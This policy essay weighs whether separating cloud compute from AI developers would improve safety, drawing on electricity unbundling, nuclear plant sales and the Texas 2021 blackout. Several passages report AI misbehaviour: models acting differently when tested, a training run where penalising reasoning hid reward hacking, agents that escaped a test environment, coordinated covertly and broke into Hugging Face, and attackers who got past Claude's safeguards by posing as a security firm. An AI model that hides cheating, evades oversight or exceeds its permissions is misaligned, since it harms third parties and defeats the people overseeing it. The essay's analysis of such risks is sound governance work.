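Unlike a power line, an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested. It can pick up clues that a situation is artificial, such as an unlikely story or an email system containing only the messages that matter to the test. It may then refuse a request that it would have granted to a real customer, or hide an ability that would have delayed its release. Researchers at OpenAI write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

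Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel engines recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, so its test results may mislead even an honest developer.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or run them on copies of real work. They can also study the model's internal calculations for signs that it has detected the test. These methods help, but if testers find no such signs, the model may not have detected the test or may have stopped showing that it has.

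### Google's shortcut penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to look for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program might change the program's tests so that they always pass.

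Penalising a model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut can make its shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google did this by accident. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with hacking, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

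Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the written reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other run. These were two small runs, and neither produced a model that Google sells, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. The direction of the change is still worrying, and Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

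A regulator could repeat Google's mistake without training a model itself. If it fined developers whenever their models' reasoning mentioned cheating or escape, a developer could avoid the fines by training its model not to mention either. The regulator would see what looked like steady progress, but it would have lost one of its few warning signs.

### What a regulator could reward or fine

Electricity regulators can tie money directly to results. Since 2002 Britain's energy regulator has rewarded or penalised the companies that run local power lines according to how many customers lose power and for how long. The companies can argue about outages caused by storms, but they can't easily hide an outage from the customers who lost power.

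After a split, an AI regulator could treat a cloud company's uptime in the same way, but not AI disasters. If it offered every developer a bonus for each year without a disaster, a careless developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 would collect the bonus 99% of the time, and a developer ten times as safe would collect it 99.9% of the time. The difference would hardly pay for a week of extra testing unless the bonus were enormous. A huge fine after a disaster may be more than the developer can pay.

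The regulator can more easily enforce duties that it can check without waiting for a disaster. It can require a developer to run agreed tests, let outsiders repeat them, protect its weights in specified ways, and report incidents on time, and it can fine a developer that fails to do so or lies about it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation of this kind from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group says that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Anyone can check whether the assessments were published, though whether OpenAI broke the law is a matter for the state's attorney general.

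A duty to publish an assessment doesn't guarantee a good one, and the fines may be too small to matter. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. European fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is harder to dismiss as a routine expense.

Fining developers for every incident they report would mostly discourage them from reporting. In US aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient with a developer that reports a failed safeguard and reserve its largest fines for concealment. It could also pay outsiders who find a serious flaw, and keep some of its own tests secret so that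 developers can't train for them.

Nuclear regulators, who also see very few disasters, track warning signs such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. They know from decades of engineering how a stuck valve might lead to a meltdown. But AI regulators would first have to learn which small failures predict large ones, and for now most of the records that could help them do so belong to the developers.

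## Who creates the hazard and who can reduce it

Almost any company on a power grid can cause an outage. A power plant can break down, a transmission company can let trees grow into its lines, and a retailer that buys too little power can leave another retailer's customers without any. Customers can destabilize the grid too, as data centers in northern Virginia have done by suddenly disconnecting in large numbers. Regulators therefore had to write rules for every stage of the unbundled industry.

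In AI, by contrast, the developer causes most of the danger, because it decides what a model learns, while the cloud company rents out general-purpose machines. But prevention depends partly on whoever owns the data center, who can guard the building against theft of even a carefully trained model and can switch the machines off. If the developer could prevent nearly all of the danger alone, the ownership of data centers would matter much less to safety than the ownership of power lines does to reliability.

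### Decisions during a model's life

The developer first chooses the training data, and can leave out material such as papers on making viruses more contagious so that the model is less able to help somebody build a weapon. The developer then chooses the training method, including which behaviour to reward. A mistake there can teach a model to hide its cheating, as happened in Google's accidental experiment. The cloud company's engineers could monitor every chip without learning which behaviour the developer was rewarding.

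The developer also decides which dangerous abilities to test for and how thoroughly. Testers often switch off some safeguards to find out the most harm a model could do, so the tests themselves carry a risk.

Executives then decide whether to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine developers, recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops Gemini, the panel couldn't tell which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Google owns its computers and OpenAI mostly rents them, but at both companies the people who want to launch a product may also make the final decision on whether it is safe.

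More companies share control of a model after its release. A business that builds on the model writes its instructions, connects it to customer records or bank accounts, and decides whether a person checks its work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether developers or buyers should be held responsible for what these systems do.

The developer can usually check its own logs for misuse, and it can withdraw a model by closing access. But a cloud company takes over part of this work when it offers the model through its own service. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it ran content filters on the OpenAI models it sold through Azure, its cloud. It had also turned on filters by default for customers who ran Llama 2, whose weights Meta lets people download, on Microsoft's platform. Meta can't monitor or withdraw a copy of Llama that somebody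 else is running, so the owner of the machines may be the only company that can shut it down.

### Where the fault lay in recent incidents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed a series of decisions at OpenAI, which the company has since described in a technical report. In May, agents in training found that they could leave notes for one another in a system meant for downloading software, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw part of this. On June 27, a security alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability but advised that the test could continue.

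A week later the agents' activity crashed the system. OpenAI's engineers found that agents had taken control of it. The engineers shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents began escaping through another weakness. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for material that would help them pass their test.

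OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own test until July 20. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent was responsible, though it didn't know which model. It eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Other companies contributed to the accident. The agents got out through weaknesses in JFrog's software, Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, and some of its users had left login credentials where anyone could find them. But OpenAI chose to test the models with some safeguards off and to carry on after the first alarm. It acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator that checked models only before release might never have looked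 at it. A cloud company that supplied the machines would probably have seen only chips running an AI model, which is what OpenAI rents them for.

Sometimes a customer creates the hazard. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. They told Claude that they worked for a security company, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop them at first, but its staff later noticed the pattern and closed the accounts. The cloud companies that rent machines to Anthropic were less able to do this, because they don't normally read what its customers ask.

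The developer's staff are likely to notice most dangers first, but they may need help dealing with them. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them in October 2026. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that people in such jobs see risks before anyone else and depend on outside experts to work out what to do about them. They worry that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to talk to those experts. A cloud company is also an outsider, but selling computing power doesn't make it an expert on how models behave.

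### Cloud companies as a check on developers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud companies to police developers. It compares compute providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. A government could watch a handful of large compute providers more easily than every company that might train a dangerous model. The proposal also covers companies that use their own data centers, so a developer couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal.

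The compute provider and the developer both help guard a model's weights. The provider supplies locks, guards and firewalls, keeps its firmware up to date, and stops one customer's work from leaking into another's. The developer controls its own staff's access and protects the programs it runs. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the provider's measures were probably good enough against opportunistic thieves if the developer also invested properly in security, but not against persistent, well-funded experts such as a foreign intelligence service.

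Separation probably does a little harm here. It creates a boundary between two security teams, and a thief can exploit anything each team has left to the other. But a large cloud can spread the cost of good security over many customers, most of whom would struggle to match that protection alone. Anthropic and OpenAI already have this boundary, so a separation law would mainly create a new one for models that cloud companies develop themselves, such as Gemini and Nova.

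American law has done little to settle who must guard what. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on certain model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the wider rule containing that control, and it formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

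Efforts to check who rents large amounts of compute have progressed further. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report foreign training runs that could produce a model useful for malicious hacking, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still lists the proposal as unfinished.

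A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from renting chips abroad that export controls would prevent them from buying. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center now needs a licence if they know the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a leading developer's cluster has tens of thousands. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

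Data center owners therefore have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. But the rule restricts customers by nationality, regardless of how carefully they test their models. An American developer that did no safety testing could rent as many chips as it could afford.

Two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one sponsor as saying that the bill would give companies legal clarity. Separating compute from models would make little difference to this kind of check, because integrated and independent clouds both earn money from suspicious customers, and neither will turn away much business unless the law requires it.

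### Counting the operations in a training run

A provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the developer's code. If a run uses $N$ chips, each capable of $R$ operations a second, for $t$ seconds, and keeps them busy for a fraction $u$ of their capacity, the total is

$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

The provider knows the number of chips $N$, their peak speed $R$ and the rental time $t$ because it needs them for the bill. It has to estimate $u$, the share of capacity used, perhaps from how much electricity the chips draw. Suppose a developer uses 40,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of capacity, the run takes about $1.24 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At 30%, it takes about $0.93 \times 10^{26}$. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ operations, so in this example,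 whether the provider questioned the run would depend on its estimate of $u$.

A developer could also split a training run between two clouds, using 20,000 chips from each. Neither provider would see a run above the threshold, although linking two distant sites makes training harder. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that a regulator can add up the operations. Even then, the regulator would miss a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with too few operations to reach the threshold.

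Separation helps most with verifying what developers report about their compute use. When a developer rents its machines, a regulator can compare its reports with the supplier's bills. To hide a large run, the developer would need the supplier's help or have to lie convincingly about what it was using the chips for. Google develops models on its own machines, so it keeps both sets of records. A law could make Google hand them over, but outsiders could not easily check that they were complete.

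But an independent provider also sees less than an integrated company. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell training from serving customers but can't see what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing is a possible solution. The hardware seals a program off from the machine's owner but can still prove to the owner which program ran, so a developer could prove it had run an agreed test without revealing its model. In 2024 the technique needed more work before it could prove such details, and it wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

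### Cutting off a customer

A cloud company can easily close a customer's account, but that stops everything the customer runs there. Heim and colleagues found that providers couldn't pick out a single dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. If Microsoft had wanted to stop one reckless experiment on machines it rented to OpenAI, it might have had to either ask OpenAI to stop it or shut down services that hospitals and businesses were using.

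A six-week suspension would also have cost Microsoft about $4.6 billion in revenue at the rate OpenAI was paying in the third quarter of 2026, not counting any lawsuit for breach of contract. OpenAI could have moved some of its work to Amazon or Oracle, perhaps permanently. Losing a customer that size would be even worse for a cloud company with no other business.

At an integrated company such as Google, the head of the cloud business could hardly cut off Gemini against the wishes of the chief executive, who oversees both. If Google cut off Anthropic instead, some of Claude's customers would probably switch to Gemini, and a judge might reasonably wonder whether safety was the real reason. An independent cloud would gain nothing from ruining one of its own customers, so separation might make the safety reason for a cut-off more credible without making a cut-off more likely.

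If the government ordered a shutdown, the cloud company would not have to choose between its customer and the public. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors, from both parties, cited the Hugging Face attack. If Congress passed it, the government could order Google to shut down a system, as well as a developer that rents its compute. The main difficulty would be finding out in time that a system was dangerous.

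### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has had a more direct say in a developer's decisions than any of these functions would give it. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or built into a product. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft told the British government that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft carried out its own safety review of each product afterwards.

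The board could delay an OpenAI release or a Microsoft product only if both companies waited for its clearance. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the April 2026 New Yorker investigation that described the test.

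OpenAI's leaders don't seem to have respected the joint board much either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its directors the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India.

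Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had said a model could skip review by a safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which reports the testimony, calls the board internal, so it may not have been the joint board.

Microsoft was again the hastier company when it launched Bing Chat in February 2023. Business Today (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about moving too fast. The chatbot soon began insulting users and giving them false information, and Microsoft had to restrict how it answered.

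These episodes count against the hope that a compute provider will restrain a developer. However, Microsoft hurried because it owned a search engine that was far behind Google's. If it had only rented compute to OpenAI, it would have been paid whether GPT-4 reached Bing in February or in June. A law that separated clouds from AI products would have removed this reason to hurry. It would probably have removed the board too, because a cloud company that doesn't plan to use a model in its own products has little reason to examine it and no obvious right to.

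It is unclear whether the board still reviews OpenAI's models. The April 2026 revision of the companies' agreement was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Under the October 2025 terms that OpenAI published, a panel of independent experts would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most work. The panel's verdict could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. The panel would thus settle a commercial question, and its check would not require anyone to decide whether a model was safe to release.

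Microsoft left the October 2025 deal with 27% of OpenAI, a stake that GeekWire valued at about $135 billion, so it gains when OpenAI launches successful products and loses if a disaster ruins the company. Because OpenAI now uses other clouds, a joint board with Microsoft alone would cover less of its business than it did in 2021. Microsoft can still decide what goes into its own products. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI about sensitive uses, such as those that affect people's physical safety.

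### Owners and renters in the safety ratings

If owning the computers made a developer more careful, or less, some sign of it might appear in safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's experts used evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the three highest scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a B is worth 3. The five American companies received these grades in four of the six areas:

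| Developer | Compute | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Mostly rents | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent owns | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | Mostly owns | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | Parent owns | D- | D | F | F |

The two renters came first and second, but this is only weak evidence for separation, because a random ordering of the five companies would produce the same result one time in ten. Including companies from other countries weakens the pattern. Mistral, the French developer that came last of all nine, trained its early models largely on rented machines.

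The changes since the previous edition are also evidence against ownership as the main explanation. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though both owned data centers throughout. Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development if their models become too dangerous, and so have Google DeepMind and Meta.

The companies differ in many other ways that could explain their grades. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and market Claude partly on caution. Google has a search business to protect. Meta built much of its AI business on models that anyone could download, and the Chinese developers work under different laws. With nine companies and at least as many plausible explanations, no statistical method can isolate the effect of owning data centers.

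Companies may also rent or own data centers for reasons connected with safety. A small group of researchers who leave a big company because they want to be more careful can't afford their own data centers, so they have to rent. Renting and caution would then go together even though neither caused the other. A law that forced Google to sell its data centers would make it rent too, but wouldn't replace its managers with more cautious people.

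The ratings are also an imperfect guide to how much harm a company is likely to do, because they depend heavily on its policies and on what it publishes. OpenAI had the second-best score and shared the top grade for risk assessment. Five weeks after the experts stopped collecting evidence, its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, which came first, rents some of its computers from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

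Economists had a better chance of isolating the effect of ownership in electricity than they do in AI, because some American states never restructured and their utilities could serve as a control group. An equivalent study of AI would need several integrated developers to lose their data centers while several similar ones kept them. No government has yet forced a developer to give up its data centers, and a law that split Google, Amazon and Microsoft at once would leave almost no similar companies to compare them with.

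## Nuclear plants and the Texas blackout as evidence on rare disasters

Nuclear plants need protection against meltdowns, and Texas power plants against cold that comes perhaps once in thirty years. In both cases the owner pays for the precaution every year, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. These risks therefore resemble those in AI safety more than ordinary outages do. American reactors seem to have stayed about as safe after changing owners, but much of the Texas power system froze in February 2021.

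### Reactors before and after their sale

At the end of 1998, utilities owned every reactor in the United States. Over the next nine years, 48 of the 103 reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics had warned that the new owners would skimp on safety.

Economists can't test this by simply comparing the two groups of reactors, because they may have differed before the sales. They can't just compare the sold reactors before and after either, because the whole industry was improving. The usual solution, called difference-in-differences, combines the two comparisons. If $S$ is the average number of unsafe events a year at the sold reactors and $U$ is the average at the others, then

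$$\text{effect of the sale} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose unsafe events fell from 1.2 to 0.7 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The drop was 0.5 at the sold reactors and 0.3 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.2 fewer events a year.

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Most of the sold reactors are in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the unsold ones are in the South. The sold reactors had also produced less power before the sales, so they may have had more room to improve.

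Hausman (2014), summarising her paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, reports that the sold reactors improved relative to the others on four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that point to a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. She calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare, but their direction was the same in several versions of the analysis.

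The sold reactors also ran more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) found that their output rose by about 10 percentage points of capacity, mainly because they had fewer and shorter outages. A reactor that went from 82% of capacity to 92% would produce about 12% more power. If it had the same number of unsafe events as before, it would have about 11% fewer per unit of power.

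The safety result is weaker than it first looked. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed the figures on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

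A lasting improvement in management should show up in most years rather than depend on two. The evidence that the sales improved everyday safety therefore seems weak, but nobody seems to have found that they made it worse. That is still a useful result, because the critics had expected a clear decline.

### What a shutdown costs the owner

Hausman attributes the improvement to unsafe events becoming expensive. A nuclear plant costs little to run, so nearly all the revenue from an extra hour of operation is profit. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, Picker (2011) puts this profit at about $120,000 an hour for a typical plant. A malfunction that closes the plant for two weeks therefore costs the owner about $40 million, plus repairs. A regulated utility would have replaced the missing power from its other plants and passed most of the extra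 cost on to its customers.

The same $120,000 an hour also makes an owner reluctant to stop for an inspection. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, wanted FirstEnergy to shut its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year and check it for cracks. The company persuaded the NRC to let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. FirstEnergy still owned power lines as well as reactors, so owning both hadn't removed the incentive to delay the inspection.

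Hausman's explanation for reactor safety depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, as well as on the market. An owner's own interest in safety is too weak because its liability for a catastrophe is limited. An owner that expects to close a plant soon also has little future profit to protect, so it may skip repairs. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so her study has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophic one.

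Another reason not to credit separation itself is that the way owners earned money also changed when the reactors were sold. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the research on output to nearly all the world's reactors. Restructuring was associated with large improvements in the United States and Canada, but with modest improvements or none elsewhere. Benson hypothesizes that reforms work best when a reactor's owner keeps the extra revenue from running it well. The American sales also concentrated reactors in a few specialist companies, and the three largest came to control more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

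AI developers already earn more when their models run well and less when they don't. Google has no regulator that lets it charge customers for Gemini's downtime. If the reactors improved because their owners could no longer pass the cost of failure on to customers, then splitting Google's cloud from its models couldn't produce the same improvement.

### Texas in February 2021

The Texas storm was a harsher test of separated owners. *Enhancing the reliability of bulk power systems* (Lo Prete and Blumsack, 2023) describes it as a one-in-thirty-year event, with more than six days of freezing weather. Most Texan homes have electric heating, so demand reached a winter record on the evening of February 14. By 1:20 the next morning, about 32% of generating capacity was offline, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, started cutting customers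 off. More than 10 million people lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, and the storm cost the state's economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

Texas had enough nominal generating capacity, but many plants failed. Frozen equipment accounted for 44% of the failures, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, for another 31%. ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario had put peak demand at 67,208 megawatts, but without the power cuts demand would have reached about 76,819 megawatts. Breakdowns at fuel-burning plants were more than two and a half times what that scenario allowed for. ERCOT's planners had also not considered that the same cold could raise demand and shut down supply at once.

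Hartley, Medlock and Hung (2023), in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, likewise reject the idea that the blackout had a single cause, since every type of power plant lost capacity. They put much of the blame on a failure to find and deal with risks in the fuel supply. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and when ERCOT cut power to some of them, the power plants that depended on their gas had even less fuel. Gas and power companies in Texas mostly had separate owners long before unbundling, so a return to integrated utilities wouldn't have brought them under common ownership.

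### A precaution that pays once in thirty years

Mays, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain how the owners could have failed to prepare without being foolish. They find that a market will spend too little on resilience if its investors dislike risk and can't trade all of it away.

Suppose the owner of a 100-megawatt gas plant can protect it from extreme cold for $1 million a year. A severe freeze comes once in thirty years on average and keeps the price of power at $9,000 per megawatt-hour for 50 hours. That was the legal maximum in Texas at the time, and according to *Electricity Market-Clearing With Extreme Events* (2024), prices often hit it during the storm. A protected plant earns

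$$100\ \text{MW} \times 50\ \text{hours} \times \$9{,}000/\text{MWh} = \$45\ \text{million}$$

while an unprotected plant freezes and earns nothing. On average, protection brings in $1.5 million a year and costs $1 million, so it is a good investment. But there is a 71% chance that the next ten years will pass without a severe freeze, in which case the owner will have spent $10 million for nothing. An investor who dislikes risk might value the uncertain $1.5 million at only $900,000 a year, and would then leave the plant unprotected.

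A contract could solve this. Electricity retailers that charge fixed prices stand to lose a lot of money in a freeze, so one of them could pay the plant $1.2 million a year for the right to buy its power at an ordinary price whenever a freeze comes. This steady income would cover the owner's cost of protection, and the retailer would pay less than the $1.5 million a year that the right is worth on average. If the plant froze, the owner would have to buy the promised power from somebody else at $9,000 and could lose $45 million. The owner's dislike of risk would now give it a reason to spend the money on protection.

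In practice, too few companies sign such contracts. A retailer with little capital can skip the contract, save the $1.2 million a year, and go bankrupt if the freeze arrives. Households have the most to lose, but a family can't usefully pay one plant to be ready, because grid operators cut off whole neighbourhoods at once. Mays and colleagues therefore discuss making retailers buy power in advance and making somebody compensate customers for the power they don't get.

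The numbers in this example are invented, but real estimates look similar. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) simulated the Texan power system under 71 years of weather. Protecting a large share of the plants from cold would be profitable on average, but severe freezes are so rare that any one investor would take a big risk. High interest rates and doubts about how plants behave in the cold make the investment even less attractive.

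Golding, Kumar and Mertens concluded in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* that protection was worthwhile for the state as a whole. They used the value of lost load, the usual measure of what an outage costs, which was $4.3 billion for the 2021 blackout according to Quartz's *Is winterizing the Texas electrical grid worth the cost*. That would justify spending $430 million a year if such a storm came every ten years, or about $143 million a year if it came every thirty. The damage to the Texan economy was at least eighteen times the value of lost load, so a planner who relied on that measure would have spent far too little on preventing the blackout.

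After the storm, Texas lowered the maximum price to $5,000. In the example, a protected plant would then earn $25 million in a freeze, or about $833,000 a year on average. Even an investor who didn't mind risk would refuse to pay $1 million for that. But the legislature also ordered the state's utility commission to require generators to protect their plants, with penalties for those that didn't.

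### Regulated utilities in the cold

In December 1989, when regulated utilities in Texas still owned both plants and lines, a freeze led to the state's first large rolling blackouts. This suggests that separating plants from lines was not the main problem. Investigators recommended better protection against the cold then and again after a storm in 2011, yet many plants still had inadequate winter plans in 2021.

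The cold spell around Christmas 2022 allows a rough comparison of Texas with integrated utilities. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility with its own plants and transmission lines, ordered rolling blackouts for the first time in its history. Duke Energy, a regulated and integrated utility, cut off customers in North and South Carolina. Texas had no rolling blackouts, although Golding (2023) notes in *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* that power plants and gas facilities there failed again. The Texan plants had much the same owners as in 2021 but were subject to new winter rules. The weather in Texas was also less severe than in 2021, so the rules don't fully explain why the state avoided blackouts.

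A regulated utility could have charged its customers for winter protection, so its investors would have taken little risk. But someone still had to decide that the protection was necessary, and managers and regulators who had gone years without a bad freeze were no better at this than the investors in separated companies. Lo Prete and Blumsack think that poor planning and a poor understanding of how the gas and power systems depend on each other did more to cause the Texas crisis than the design of the market. They accept that the market gave owners too little reason to prepare, and think requiring protection may work better than leaving the choice to each owner.

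Mays and colleagues' account of why private owners underprepare seems right, but it seems doubtful that integration would have solved the problem. Unbundling electricity removed the guarantee that customers would pay for precautions. AI developers have never had that guarantee, whether or not they own data centers, so separating compute from models wouldn't remove it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

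Hausman's explanation would apply to AI only if small failures cost developers a lot of money. In June 2026, Anthropic did have to stop selling its best models. It had just released Fable 5 to the public and the more powerful Mythos 5 to selected customers. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

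The reason for the order is known mainly from press reports. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the order didn't specify the government's security concerns. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways to get around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that two days after the order, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning and called the episode a misunderstanding. On the government's account, the company lost the use of its models because of a weakness in their safeguards and its response to the warning, and apparently not because of any disaster.

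Both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A nuclear plant that closed for the same 19 days would lose about $55 million. Anthropic's loss is harder to estimate because customers could use its older models instead. But the episode shows that a weakness can cost a developer sales before it causes a catastrophe, as Hausman's explanation requires.

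The AI case still falls well short of the nuclear one. Equipment shuts a reactor down automatically when certain things go wrong, and the owner has to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI model keeps running when somebody gets around its safeguards, so the company loses no money until someone notices and decides to act. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, so OpenAI had no sales to lose by causing the accident.

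A reactor's owner also knows roughly which failures will close the plant. Suppose an AI developer knew that a certain kind of weakness would lead to a withdrawal costing it $200 million, and that extra testing would cut the chance of such a weakness from 10% to 5% per release. The testing would be worth up to $10 million per release. A developer that can't tell what will trigger a withdrawal can't do this calculation, and may decide that good relations with officials are a better investment. Anthropic said after the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear process set out in law. The company had an interest in saying so, but Hausman's explanation also depends on owners being able to predict what the regulator will do.

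Withdrawals, like fines, could discourage developers from reporting weaknesses. If a developer reports a weakness promptly, a regulator could let the model stay on the market while the developer fixes the weakness, unless it is very dangerous.

### Who would bear the loss after a split

When a utility sold a reactor, the buyer got nearly everything that affected the reactor's safety: the machinery, the fuel, the operators, the guards and the duty to obey the NRC. The buyer also got the income, so the company that would lose money in a shutdown was the one that could prevent it.

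The exception was the power grid. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and normally uses outside electricity to cool itself. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down after the plant lost both outside power and its backup generators. Tsai, in *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, examined grid problems that made American reactors shut down or lose outside power between 1990 and 2011. These problems became significantly more likely after restructuring. Tsai attributes the increase to new ways of running the grid, which carried more power over longer distances, and found no sign that power companies were neglecting their lines. So the one part of the hazard outside the reactor owner's control may have got worse, even though safety at the reactors themselves did not decline.

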